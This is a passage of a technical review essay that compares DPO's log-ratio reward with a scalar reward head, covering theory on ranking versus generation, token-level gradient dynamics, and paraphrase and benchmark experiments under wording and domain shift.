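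Their Theorem 1 constructs a log-ratio with this property. Start from the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), and leave the incorrect responses alone. The probabilities now add up to more than one, so divide them all by their total, Z(x):

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(δ/β) / Z(x) if y is correct

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) / Z(x) if y is incorrect

The log-ratio reward is then δ − β log Z(x) for every correct response and −β log Z(x) for every incorrect one. Every correct response scores exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. Because Z(x) is greater than one, the total probability of a correct response has grown by less than a factor of exp(δ/β).

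With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.39. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new model writes one about once in 135 million. The new model still almost never writes a correct answer, but its log-ratio ranks every pair correctly.

A corollary extends this to problems of growing size. Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its probability of a correct answer falls no faster than one over some power of the prompt's length, because a reasonable number of attempts will then usually produce a correct answer. If the reference model is not an efficient generator, the new model need not be one either. If the new model were efficient, its success probability would still meet this definition after being divided by the constant exp(δ/β), so the reference model would have been efficient too. If the reference model's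 chance of success halves with every step added to a problem, a factor of 7.39 makes up for fewer than three added steps.

### How far the theorem reaches

The factor exp(δ/β) is constant, but it can be large. A margin of 0.2 corresponds to only 55% confidence under the Bradley–Terry formula, and the training loss keeps falling as the margin widens. At a margin of 2, or 88% confidence, the factor is about 485 million when β = 0.1. The model that wrote one correct answer in a billion would now answer correctly about a third of the time.

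Suppose any log-ratio reward scores every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one. Then the ratio of a correct response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference must be at least exp(δ/β) times the same ratio for any incorrect response. The trained model's odds of writing a correct answer must then be at least exp(δ/β) times the reference's. So separating all possible correct and incorrect responses by a wide margin requires a model that writes much better than its reference. But ranking accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margin, and training only encourages wide margins on the pairs in the data.

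Theorem 1 also shows only that a suitable model exists. It leaves open whether gradient descent finds one from a limited number of pairs, and that is what Swamy and colleagues' argument is about. Their look-ahead formula applies to the constructed model too, since its token probabilities must reflect how likely each prefix is to lead to a correct answer. If the reference model would finish correctly from some prefix with probability p, the tokens up to that point have earned a total reward of

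β log[ 1 + (exp(δ/β) − 1) p ]

apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, this is less than 0.001 when p is one in a thousand and about 0.05 when p is one in ten. It reaches the full 0.2 only when a correct answer is certain. A model that rarely succeeds can therefore leave most token probabilities almost unchanged until the response is nearly complete, when the remaining work is close to checking. The look-ahead is a much smaller burden here than the general formula suggests, although wider margins require the changes to begin earlier.

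### The Hamiltonian cycle test

Razin and colleagues used the problem of finding Hamiltonian cycles in graphs to test whether training finds such a solution. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. It is easy to check a proposed route by looking up each step in the list of edges, but no known method finds such routes quickly in all large graphs.

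The researchers generated 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs, each with ten vertices. They planted a random cycle in each graph and then added every other possible edge with a probability of 20%. The prompt listed the edges. The chosen response was an ordering of the vertices that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response was an ordering that did not. They trained both rewards from Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters, using β = 0.01 for the log-ratio. They then sampled one answer to every training and test prompt from the log-ratio's model. The averages over three random seeds were:

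| | Log-ratio | Scalar head |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Test accuracy | 0.993 | 0.980 |
| Correct cycles generated | 0 | not applicable |

The log-ratio led by fewer than three of the 200 test pairs, so the two rewards effectively tied. The results were similar with other learning rates, values of β, graph sizes and numbers of edges. Both rewards also fitted the training pairs perfectly, so capacity was not a constraint here.

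The model wrote no correct answers in 1,200 attempts, one per prompt, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.25%. A random ordering would match the planted cycle only about once in 181,000 tries, so training could have made correct answers much more likely without producing one in the sample. Even at a 0.25% success rate, though, the model would still be poor at writing correct answers, and it ranked more than 99% of unfamiliar pairs correctly.

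The choice of task is a more serious limitation. In a graph problem, every mistake is a missing edge, and the prompt lists all the edges. There is no such clear procedure for judging a summary or a piece of advice, and the relevant evidence may be spread across the whole response. The experiment disproves the claim that a log-ratio must learn to write correct answers before it can rank them, but it doesn't rule out that the log-ratio needs more preference data than a scalar head on ordinary language. One synthetic task and a one-billion-parameter network are also too little evidence for firm conclusions about large chat models.

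### Weaker policies and less accurate rankings

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate the claim that DPO produces weaker policies from the claim that its reward ranks answers less accurately. Swamy and colleagues' main results are about policies. Razin and colleagues accept that generation–verification gaps may help explain why DPO policies often do worse than RLHF policies, and reject only the claim that these gaps also make DPO's reward less accurate at ranking.

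A log-ratio can rank responses well even if its policy writes poorly, because ranking only requires raising the probability of good responses relative to bad ones, while writing well requires putting most of the probability on good responses. DPO can also produce a bad policy for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of writing, such as the limited range of rewards that a finite network can express. Gopalan warned in the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* that this limit can even leave the policy worse than it was before training. A weak DPO policy is therefore poor evidence that its log-ratio ranks badly.

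There is less evidence that the difficulty of writing good answers makes the log-ratio worse at ranking them. If it did, the ranking gap should be largest on tasks where checking is much easier than writing, yet the log-ratio tied with the scalar head on Hamiltonian cycles. It also matched or beat the scalar head when Razin and colleagues moved from chat to maths and code, where checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Swamy and colleagues did find a ranking gap on summaries, but it could have another cause. A direct test would measure the ranking accuracy of both rewards on the two-word and ROUGE-L tasks. If the log-ratio still ranked less accurately there, the difficulty of writing could not be the reason.

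## How does training on one pair change the reward of a response with different words?

A reward model trains on a limited set of responses and then scores new ones, so its accuracy depends on how each training step changes the rewards of responses outside that set. If a step that favours "yes" over "no" also favours "certainly" over "nope", the model has learned something about agreement, not just about two words.

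Razin and colleagues calculated how training on one pair changes the reward of other responses, for both kinds of reward. They concluded that with a scalar head, a preference carries over to responses with similar hidden representations, while with the log-ratio, the effect depends much more on which tokens the responses share. They propose that this difference, rather than the difficulty of writing good answers, causes the ranking gap. They adapted the log-ratio calculation from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which studied why DPO can lower the probability of chosen responses.

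### One gradient step

Take a training pair with prompt x, chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, and an unseen response y′ to a prompt x′, which may or may not be the same as x. Gradient descent subtracts η∇ℓ from the parameters, where ℓ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the pair, ∇ℓ is its gradient and η is the learning rate. When η is small, the reward of the unseen response changes by

Δr(x′, y′) ≈ −η ⟨∇r(x′, y′), ∇ℓ⟩

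The angle brackets stand for an inner product, and the approximation drops terms of order η². Differentiating the loss gives

∇ℓ = −g [∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻)], where g = σ( r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺) )

The number g is the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the wrong order, so it shrinks as training fits the pair. Because g is always positive, it affects the size of the step but not its direction. The unseen response gains reward if its gradient is more closely aligned with the chosen response's gradient than with the rejected one's.

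To get readable formulas, Razin and colleagues hold all hidden representations fixed and train only the last layer, which is the vector u for the scalar head and the unembedding matrix U for the log-ratio. For the scalar head, the gradient of u · h(x, y) with respect to u is just h(x, y), so

Δr(x′, y′) = η g ⟨h(x′, y′), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩

This is exact because the reward is linear in u. A response with entirely new words still gains reward if the network represents it more like the chosen response than the rejected one.

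The log-ratio takes more work, because each token has its own row in U and the softmax ties all the rows together. To raise the log-probability of one token, gradient descent moves that token's row towards the hidden representation of the preceding text. It also moves every row away from that representation, in proportion to each token's current probability. Adding this up over all the tokens gives

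Δr(x′, y′) ≈ η g β² [ Σ ρₖₗ(y⁺) ⟨h′ₖ, h⁺ₗ⟩ − Σ ρₖₗ(y⁻) ⟨h′ₖ, h⁻ₗ⟩ ]

Here h′ₖ is the representation the network uses to predict token k of the unseen response, computed from the prompt x′ and the response's first k − 1 tokens. The vectors h⁺ₗ and h⁻ₗ are the corresponding representations at position l of the chosen and rejected responses. Both sums run over every pair of k and l, so the formula compares each position in the unseen response with each position in the training responses. One factor of β comes from the loss and the other from the reward being measured.

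The coefficient ρ brings in the tokens themselves. Call the unseen response's token at position k "a" and the training response's token at position l "b". Let p and q be the model's next-token probabilities at those two positions. Then

ρ = 1[a = b] − q(a) − p(b) + Σ p(w) q(w)

The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they differ. The next two are the probability of the unseen token in the training context and the probability of the training token in the unseen context. The last term, a sum over every token w in the vocabulary, measures how much the two sets of predictions overlap. The coefficient lies between −2 and 2.

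### When the coefficient turns negative

If the tokens match, the coefficient cannot be negative, because it equals (1 − q(a))(1 − p(a)) plus the overlap on all other tokens. Training on a token therefore moves the reward of the same token in similar contexts in the same direction, much as it would with a scalar head.

If the tokens differ, the coefficient is negative whenever q(a) + p(b) is larger than the overlap. This tends to happen when each token would have been likely in the other's place, as with synonyms. For example, if both contexts give "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 50% each, the coefficient between the two words is −0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. Two rare words with a probability of 1% each, in contexts whose predictions overlap by 0.3, have a coefficient of −0.01 − 0.01 + 0.3 = +0.28.

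This happens because the probabilities at each position add up to one, so making "yes" more likely leaves less probability for other words that could go there, such as "certainly". Training on a pair can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response and raise the reward of a paraphrase of the rejected one.

But that alone doesn't produce a wrong ranking, because ranking depends on the difference between two rewards, and the competition may lower both by the same amount.

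### A one-token example

Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "certainly", "no" and "nope" 0.2 each. We then train it for one step on a pair in which "yes" is the preferred answer and "no" is the rejected one.

Both answers follow the same prompt, so the softmax terms in their gradients cancel. As *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) points out for one-token answers, DPO moves the rows of the chosen and rejected tokens in exactly opposite directions. The rows for "certainly" and "nope" don't move at all. In units of η g β ‖h(x)‖², the changes are:

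| Answer | Probability before | Change in raw score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | +1 | +0.8 |
| certainly | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| no | 0.2 | −1 | −1.2 |
| nope | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The last two columns differ because of the softmax. Raising the score of "yes" adds more to the softmax's denominator than lowering the score of "no" removes, because "yes" is more probable. The log of the denominator rises by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which lowers every log-probability by that amount.

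The coefficients give the same result. The overlap is 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28, so the coefficient of "certainly" is −0.32 with "yes" and −0.12 with "no", a difference of −0.2. The unseen word's probability cancels in this subtraction, so every word other than "yes" and "no" gets the same change, whatever it means. If "no" had started out more probable than "yes", both unseen words would have gained reward instead.

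So "certainly" loses reward even though it means the same as "yes", and it stays tied with "nope". More training doesn't break the tie. If training continued until the raw scores of "yes" and "no" had each moved by 1, the probability of "yes" would be about 70%, "no" about 5%, and "certainly" and "nope" about 13% each. The tie only affects pairs in which both words are new, and the log-ratio still correctly ranks "certainly" above "no" and "yes" above "nope".

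A scalar head can separate the two new words, "certainly" and "nope", if the network represents them well. Suppose the representations are (1, 0) for "yes", (0.8, 0.6) for "certainly", (−1, 0) for "no" and (−0.8, 0.6) for "nope", where the first coordinate tracks agreement. The difference between "yes" and "no" is (2, 0), so the training step raises the reward of "certainly" by 1.6 η g and lowers that of "nope" by the same amount. With worse representations, the scalar head could just as easily learn the wrong order.

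The scalar head scores an answer after the network has processed it, so it can use whatever the network has learned about the meaning of "certainly". When the log-ratio scores a one-word answer, the network never processes that answer as input. In a longer response, the network processes every token except the last, so the one-word example is the worst case for the log-ratio.

### A theorem about unseen tokens

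Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues generalizes the example to any number of training pairs and steps. It assumes that:

1. The hidden representations stay fixed.
2. Every training response is one token long.
3. Some choice of u and some choice of U would rank every training pair correctly.

The reference model is the starting model, and the learning rate has to be small enough for gradient descent to converge. The test pairs also have one-token responses, none of which appears as a response in the training data. Their prompts may or may not appear in the training data.

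Under these conditions, both rewards eventually fit the training pairs perfectly. The log-ratio's accuracy on the test pairs is nevertheless exactly 0.5 at every step of training, however well the starting matrix U captures the meanings of words. The scalar head eventually gets at least those test pairs right that a particular vector u* ranks correctly. This vector is the shortest u that satisfies

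⟨u, h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩ ≥ 1 for every training pair

It is known as the max-margin separator, because its direction leaves the widest possible gap on the training pair that is hardest to separate.

For the proof, Razin and colleagues rewrite both training problems as logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a linear classifier. The scalar head's input for each pair is h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻). The log-ratio's input is a matrix with βh(x) in the chosen token's row, −βh(x) in the rejected token's row and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent therefore never changes the row of a token that is missing from the training responses. Subtracting the rewards of two such tokens cancels the softmax denominators and leaves only the unchanged rows, so the difference is zero. This tie counts as half a correct answer.

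The scalar-head result follows from a 2018 theorem by Daniel Soudry and colleagues. They proved that when a linear classifier can separate the data perfectly, gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction of the max-margin separator. Theorem 2's guarantee for the scalar head therefore holds only if u* ranks the unseen pairs well.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) has a related one-step result, in which a response that never appears in the data gets no preference signal and DPO does not update the policy at that response. In practice, a large preference dataset contains most common tokens, so few real test pairs consist only of tokens absent from training. Theorem 2 therefore can't directly explain the gap on ordinary text. Any effect there would have to come from the weaker dependence on tokens in the double sum.

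### New prompts with familiar responses

The same mathematics also gives conditions under which the log-ratio generalizes well. When all responses are one token long, a training step changes the reward margin between a test pair's chosen response a and its rejected response b by

η g β² × m × ⟨h(x′), h(x)⟩

The number m is the number of responses that have the same role in both pairs minus the number that switch roles. If the test pair is also "yes" over "no", m is 2, and if it is "no" over "yes", m is −2. If the pairs share no responses, m is 0, as in Theorem 2.

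When m is 2, the change depends only on how similar the prompts' representations are, so the log-ratio can also generalize through representations. Im and Li (2024) proved a generalization guarantee for this case in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*. Their prompts ask whether the model would make a statement, such as one expressing caution about risky investments. For each value, prompts with statements that fit it form one cluster, and prompts with statements that go against it form another. All prompts in a cluster have the same chosen and rejected responses.

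Im and Li also train only U. They assume that the prompts' representations share a common component and that different values lie along perpendicular directions. They found roughly this structure in Llama-3.1-8B. With K values and Q training prompts per cluster, and some further conditions on the noise, the log-ratio's error rate on new prompts is very likely to be at most

2KQ² exp(−Q/45)

For ten values, the bound falls to about 5% at 880 prompts per cluster. The number of prompts needed per cluster grows only logarithmically with the number of values. Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on up to 16 values, updating either the last layer alone or the full network. In both cases, the reward margins on new prompts grew much like those on the training prompts.

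This result is compatible with Theorem 2, since m is 2 in one setting and 0 in the other. A model that always answers "Yes" or "No" is close to Im and Li's setting. Free-form responses fall in between, because they repeat many tokens from the training data but combine them in new ways. Im and Li tested only on data from the training distribution and left other distributions to future work.

### What changes when the whole network trains

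The exact tie in Theorem 2 depends on the fixed representations. If h(x) can also change, a step that prefers "yes" to "no" moves it in the direction U(yes) − U(no), the difference between the two words' rows. The raw score of "certainly" then changes in proportion to

⟨U(certainly), U(yes) − U(no)⟩

If the rows of U for "certainly" and "yes" are similar, training raises the probability of "certainly" relative to "nope", so the log-ratio ranks the new pair correctly. The information about word meanings in U, which made no difference in Theorem 2, helps here.

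Razin, Malladi and colleagues analysed this case by treating each hidden representation as a set of freely adjustable numbers. They also trained three models on single prompts with one-token answers. When they trained the models to prefer "Yes" to "No", the tokens that gained the most probability included variants of "Yes" in lower case or with a leading space. Training on one token can therefore raise the probability of others with the same meaning, which Theorem 2's assumptions rule out.

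The direction can also be unhelpful when the chosen and rejected words are close in meaning, because subtracting one row from the other removes much of what they share. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more probable.

Razin and colleagues acknowledge that training the full network adds architecture-dependent terms to their formulas. They argue from experiments that these terms don't cancel the log-ratio's dependence on tokens.

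### The Persona experiment

Their most controlled test uses prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that express personality traits. Each prompt asks the model whether it agrees with a statement. The researchers took statements about agreeableness and used 80 for training and 40 for testing. They wrote the replies by hand and always labelled agreement as the chosen response:

| | Chosen (agrees) | Rejected (disagrees) |
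|---|---|---|
| Training replies | "A truthful reply is yes / sure" | "Considering the statement, I say no / never" |
| | "In my view, the answer is yes / sure" | "My judgement: no / never" |
| Paraphrases, used only for testing | "My response would be certainly / absolutely" | "I lean toward not really / nope" |

Each prompt received one chosen and one rejected reply at random. The researchers trained both rewards from four small models (Pythia-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B) with three random seeds each. They trained all parameters for 50 passes through the data, with β = 0.01 for the log-ratio. The average accuracies were:

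| Replies | Prompts | Scalar head | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1.000 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1.000 | 0.019 |

On the test prompts, the log-ratio ranked fewer than 1 in 40 paraphrased pairs correctly. Raising or lowering the learning rate or β gave similar results. The log-ratio ranked every pair correctly on new prompts when the replies were familiar, which is consistent with Im and Li's result.

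The scalar head's success also fits the theory. Razin and colleagues computed the max-margin separator from the models' representations before any reward training. It ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the base models. The representations already differed between agreement and disagreement, so training only had to fit the scalar head to that difference.

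The researchers also tested a related reward that uses the probability of "Yes" to judge the response, and it ranked the paraphrases perfectly too. Like the log-ratio, this reward is a token probability that depends on U, but the network reads the whole response before predicting "Yes". The weakness therefore doesn't affect every reward based on token probabilities, and it seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens.

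### Why the score is near zero

Theorem 2 predicts an accuracy of 0.5, and a reward that had learned nothing useful about the paraphrases would also score about 0.5. The log-ratio scored 0.02, so it almost always gave the wrong reply the higher reward.

Razin and colleagues attribute this to the negative coefficients, which can make training on the original replies move the rewards of their paraphrases in the opposite direction. This can happen with longer replies because the contexts differ once the chosen and rejected replies diverge, so the softmax terms that cancelled in the one-token example no longer cancel. Training can then lower the score of a word that would have fitted well in a chosen sentence and raise the score of one that would have fitted in a rejected sentence.

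A simpler explanation is the opening words. Both agreeing paraphrases start with "My", as do two of the four rejected training replies. Both disagreeing paraphrases start with "I", but none of the training replies do. The formula for one-token responses applies at the first position, with "My" as the test pair's chosen token and "I" as its rejected one. The overlap m is −1 for training pairs whose rejected reply starts with "My" and 0 for the others.

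The prompts also have similar representations, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, where Im and Li found a large shared component across Persona statements. So training should lower the reward of "My" relative to "I" on nearly every prompt. Later words could add to this effect or offset it. For instance, "I" appears in the middle of two rejected replies, but there it follows different text and is normally a different token because of the space before it.

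This explanation still supports the view that the log-ratio relies on superficial wording, since an opening "My" has nothing to do with agreement. But the near-zero score may then depend on how the researchers happened to phrase four test replies. If the agreeing paraphrases had started with "In" and the disagreeing ones with "Considering", the same dependence on tokens would have raised the score. Giving both paraphrases the same opening would show how much of the effect comes from the words that carry the meaning.

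The experiment has only two paraphrases on each side, so only four test pairings are possible. Repeating them across 120 prompts, four models and three seeds shows that the result is reproducible for these replies, but not whether it holds for other wordings. The experiment does show that two rewards can fit the same training pairs perfectly and then rank the same paraphrases in opposite orders.

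The set of replies is also small enough that "agreement is better" and "these four sentences are better than those four" both fit the training data perfectly. The scalar head behaved as if it had learned the first rule, and the log-ratio as if it had learned something closer to the second. Ordinary preference data contain thousands of different responses, so a rule about a few fixed phrases would fit them poorly. When Razin and colleagues trained on real chat data, the log-ratio ranked more than half of the paraphrased pairs correctly.

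## Does the gap appear when the wording changes or when the subject changes?

If the log-ratio depends too much on particular words, it should be less accurate than the scalar head when responses use new wording, but not necessarily when the subject changes. Razin and colleagues found roughly this pattern on ordinary preference data. After training on chat, the scalar head was about 6 points more accurate on reworded responses, while the log-ratio was about 10 points more accurate on maths and code.

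These averages are less clear-cut than they look. The scalar head's lead was barely larger on paraphrases than on the original responses. About three-quarters of the log-ratio's lead on maths and code comes from one set of maths problems, where the right and wrong answers also differ in style. Lin and colleagues trained on the same chat dataset and got the opposite result on the same benchmark.

### How the experiments worked

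Razin and colleagues used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both rewards from each model with three random seeds, which gives 18 comparisons on every test.

Razin and colleagues trained the log-ratio reward and the scalar reward head once on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback and once on 1,000 maths pairs from part of RewardMATH. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH as a benchmark of correct and incorrect solutions. Both rewards had the same learning rate and five passes through the data, with β = 0.01 for the log-ratio. By the end, each ranked more than 99.3% of its training pairs correctly on average, so both had fit the data.

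The seven tests had 200 pairs each and were the same for both training sets. One was held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and three were paraphrased, French and Spanish versions of those pairs. The other three were held-out RewardMATH pairs, a sample of RewardBench's maths pairs and a sample of its code pairs.

To make the paraphrases, the researchers told GPT-4.1 to keep the meaning and nuance of each response but reuse as little of its wording as possible. They then read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 valid. The exception was a response to a prompt with only one correct answer, such as the name of a country, which can't be reworded. GPT-5 mini compared all 400 paraphrases with the originals and flagged nine as possibly invalid. The researchers report no similar check on the translations.

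These checks test whether the paraphrases keep the original meaning, but not whether the preference labels still hold. If a response was rejected partly for clumsy wording, GPT-4.1 may have fixed the wording, and the original label may no longer be right. Less reliable labels could therefore explain some of the accuracy that both rewards lose on paraphrases. Having a judge compare the rewritten pairs would show how much.

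### Rewording after training on chat

The accuracies after training on UltraFeedback, averaged over models and seeds, were:

| Test | Kind of shift | Scalar head | Log-ratio | Scalar head's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | None | 75.2 | 64.6 | +10.6 |
| Paraphrased | Wording | 68.7 | 57.9 | +10.8 |
| French | Wording | 64.5 | 61.6 | +2.9 |
| Spanish | Wording | 66.2 | 61.2 | +5.0 |
| RewardBench maths | Domain | 51.3 | 73.7 | −22.4 |
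| RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4 | 59.3 | +0.1 |
| RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4 | 83.0 | −7.6 |

The three wording shifts average 66.5% for the scalar head and 60.2% for the log-ratio. The three domain shifts average 62.1% and 72.0%.

The scalar head was more accurate than the log-ratio in all 18 comparisons on the original pairs and all 18 on the paraphrases. It was also more accurate in 16 of 18 comparisons in Spanish and 13 of 18 in French. In French, the log-ratio was more accurate in two comparisons, and the other three were within one point. The scalar head was clearly better at ranking reworded chat responses in this experiment.

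It's less clear that rewording hurts the log-ratio more. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both rewards by between 6 and 7 points, while translation into French lowered the scalar head's accuracy by 10.7 points and the log-ratio's by only 3.0. The log-ratio's accuracy had less room to fall, since it started closer to the 50% that guessing would give, but the results are still mixed after adjusting for this. On paraphrases, the log-ratio kept 54% of its margin above 50%, compared with 74% for the scalar head. In French, it kept 79%, compared with 58% for the scalar head.

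Razin and colleagues attribute the large gap on the original pairs to a mild wording shift there also, because new responses to similar prompts have a familiar structure but different words. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the gap shrinks in translation. A French response shares far fewer tokens with the English training data than an English paraphrase does. A reward that relied on familiar tokens should therefore do worst in French, but the log-ratio was 3.7 points more accurate in French than on the paraphrases.

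Translation may preserve other features that the log-ratio relies on, such as length, lists, numbers and the order of points, while an instruction to avoid the original wording could change them. The French result is also uncertain. Razin and colleagues' error ranges measure variation between seeds, but all 18 comparisons use the same 200 pairs. The choice of those pairs alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 3 points, roughly as large as the French gap.

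Scalar heads are also sensitive to wording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the inputs to leading reward models in ways that should not change the ranking, and accuracy sometimes fell well below random guessing. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs. If the log-ratio's problem is mainly wording, the same training might help it, but that would need to be tested separately.

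### Why the maths results depend on how the pairs were made

The log-ratio's largest lead by far is 22.4 points, on RewardBench maths. Without that test, its average lead under domain shift would be 3.8 points instead of 9.9. The maths lead also disappears on RewardMATH, even though both test maths and draw on the same collection of 500 problems, MATH500.

*AceMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, describes how RewardBench and RewardMATH differ. In RewardBench, a person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect one. In RewardMATH, the correct solution is a GPT-4 rewrite, and each problem has nine incorrect solutions from various models. The human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed than the machine-written ones, partly because people often skip steps, as Kim and colleagues point out on their project page.

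A reward can therefore rank many RewardBench maths pairs correctly just by favouring the shorter solution. A log-ratio could easily come to favour shorter solutions because it is a sum over tokens. If training has lowered the probability of most tokens, each extra token reduces the reward, so the shorter solution tends to score higher. Length is a much weaker clue to the correct solution in RewardMATH, which would explain why the log-ratio's lead disappears there. Razin and colleagues don't report how often the shorter solution is correct in their sample, but this would be easy to check by counting tokens.

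The scalar head's 51.3% on the RewardBench pairs may also reflect style. Its rewards for the two solutions differed by 1.09 standard deviations on average, slightly more than for ordinary chat pairs, so it did not score them as equally good. It also beat the log-ratio in 4 of the 18 comparisons, although its average was far lower. Both results would make sense if some scalar heads gave higher rewards to the human style and others to the more detailed machine style, and these differences roughly cancelled in the average.

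Kim and colleagues give another reason not to treat these scores as a measure of mathematical judgement. When they used various reward models to improve a policy, each reward model's score on RewardMATH strongly predicted how much the policy improved, but its score on RewardBench's maths pairs had almost no relation to the improvement. One small scalar-head model, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, was among the best on the RewardBench pairs but did worse on RewardMATH than the model that came last on RewardBench.

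### The same pairs after training on maths

When Razin and colleagues trained on RewardMATH instead, the result on the RewardBench maths pairs reversed:

| Test | Kind of shift | Scalar head | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH | None | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench maths | Wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Paraphrased | Domain | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| French | Domain | 48.4 | 47.5 |
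| Spanish | Domain | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardBench code | Domain | 60.4 | 74.0 |

On the same 200 maths pairs, the scalar head now leads by 47.3 points, the largest difference in either direction. The researchers call these pairs a wording shift here because the training data are also about maths. The log-ratio's accuracy on them is 22 points lower after training on maths than after training on chat, which is hard to explain if its scores reflected the quality of the mathematics in either case.

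The log-ratio ranked 97.2% of the held-out RewardMATH pairs correctly but did no better than guessing on RewardBench, where people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. This is strong evidence that the log-ratio depends on the surface form of a solution. Razin and colleagues' theory gives a plausible reason. Training raised the probability of phrasing typical of GPT-4's solutions, and on RewardBench any preference for that phrasing would counteract whatever the log-ratio had learned about correctness. A learned preference for longer solutions would have the same effect, though, so the result doesn't show that the wording is responsible.

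The scalar head's near-perfect score should also be treated with some caution. Razin and colleagues sampled their training pairs at random, and most problems in RewardMATH have several pairs with the same correct solution. If each correct solution is paired with each of its nine incorrect ones, a random 1,000 pairs would include about 90% of the problems. Most RewardBench test problems and their correct answers would then have appeared in training. The scalar head may have scored well by matching known answers in new wording rather than by judging unfamiliar solutions.

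That makes the comparison cleaner in one respect, because the problem and its answer stay the same and only the form of the solution changes. But it also makes 98.8% a poor estimate of how well the scalar head would judge new problems. The 97% that both rewards achieved on RewardMATH is a poor estimate for the same reason. According to *AceMath*, most reward models rank the correct solution above all nine incorrect ones in only about 30% of problems or fewer. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters are unlikely to have learned to check mathematics so much better from 1,000 pairs.

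The chat results in the table are weak evidence about either reward, because no accuracy is above 50%. Two rewards that learned nothing useful about chat from maths pairs will score about the same whatever their form. Razin and colleagues conclude that the log-ratio is comparable or better under domain shift, and its average accuracy of 51.7% is close to the scalar head's 50.5%. But the log-ratio was slightly less accurate on all four chat tests, and its average is higher only because of its lead on code.

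Across both training sets, both rewards did clearly better than guessing on only three of the eight domain-shift tests. On those three, the log-ratio led twice on code and tied on RewardMATH. So the evidence for a real advantage under domain shift comes mostly from code.

### Why might the log-ratio do better on code?

Differences in style can't easily explain the code results. As Lambert and colleagues describe, the correct and incorrect programs in RewardBench often differ by only one or two tokens, so their length and formatting are nearly the same. The log-ratio led by 7.6 points after training on chat and by 13.6 after training on maths. Both tests used the same 200 programs, so the two results aren't independent, but the lead is large enough to take seriously.

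Razin and colleagues leave the cause to future work. Their theory predicts that the scalar head loses its advantage when the subject changes, but it doesn't predict that the log-ratio gains one.

As with RM-Bench, a token-by-token score may be more sensitive to small differences. The two programs are identical up to the first changed token, so their log-ratio terms before that token are equal and cancel when we compare the rewards. The difference in reward comes only from the changed token and the text after it.

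The sizes of the reward margins don't fit this well. After training on chat, the scalar head's rewards for the two programs differed by 0.41 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.32 for the log-ratio. Both margins are much smaller than on chat pairs, as expected for nearly identical texts. The scalar head did respond to the changed token, but it ranked the wrong program higher more often than the log-ratio did.

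The log-ratio might also reflect what the model learned about code before preference training. If preference training generally makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely, it would lower the log-ratio of a buggy program, because a bug is often an unlikely token in its context. This would happen even if the training pairs contained no code, which would explain how a log-ratio trained only on maths could still rank 74.0% of the code pairs correctly. A new scalar head has no comparable connection to the model's predictions, so it has to learn from the preference pairs which features of a program are good.

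This is only a hypothesis, but it is easy to check. If it is right, the reference model's probabilities should already favour most of the correct programs, and the log-ratio should mostly succeed on the pairs where they do. The hypothesis might also explain the log-ratio's lead on RM-Bench.

### Why did Lin and colleagues get different results?

Lin and colleagues found almost no average gap on familiar pairs, but Razin and colleagues found a gap of 10.6 points. Lin and colleagues also found that the scalar head did better than the log-ratio reward when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles. That looks like a change of subject, and if Razin and colleagues are right, a change of subject should not favour the scalar head.

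We could try to resolve this by calling Lin and colleagues' tests wording shifts, but neither study measured how many tokens the training and test responses share, or how similar they are in meaning, so one can choose the label after seeing the result. There is some reason to call them wording shifts, because most of Lin and colleagues' datasets contain chat, question answering or summaries, and moving between these changes less than moving from chat to code. A summary of a news article is also the same kind of text as a summary of a Reddit post, with different vocabulary.

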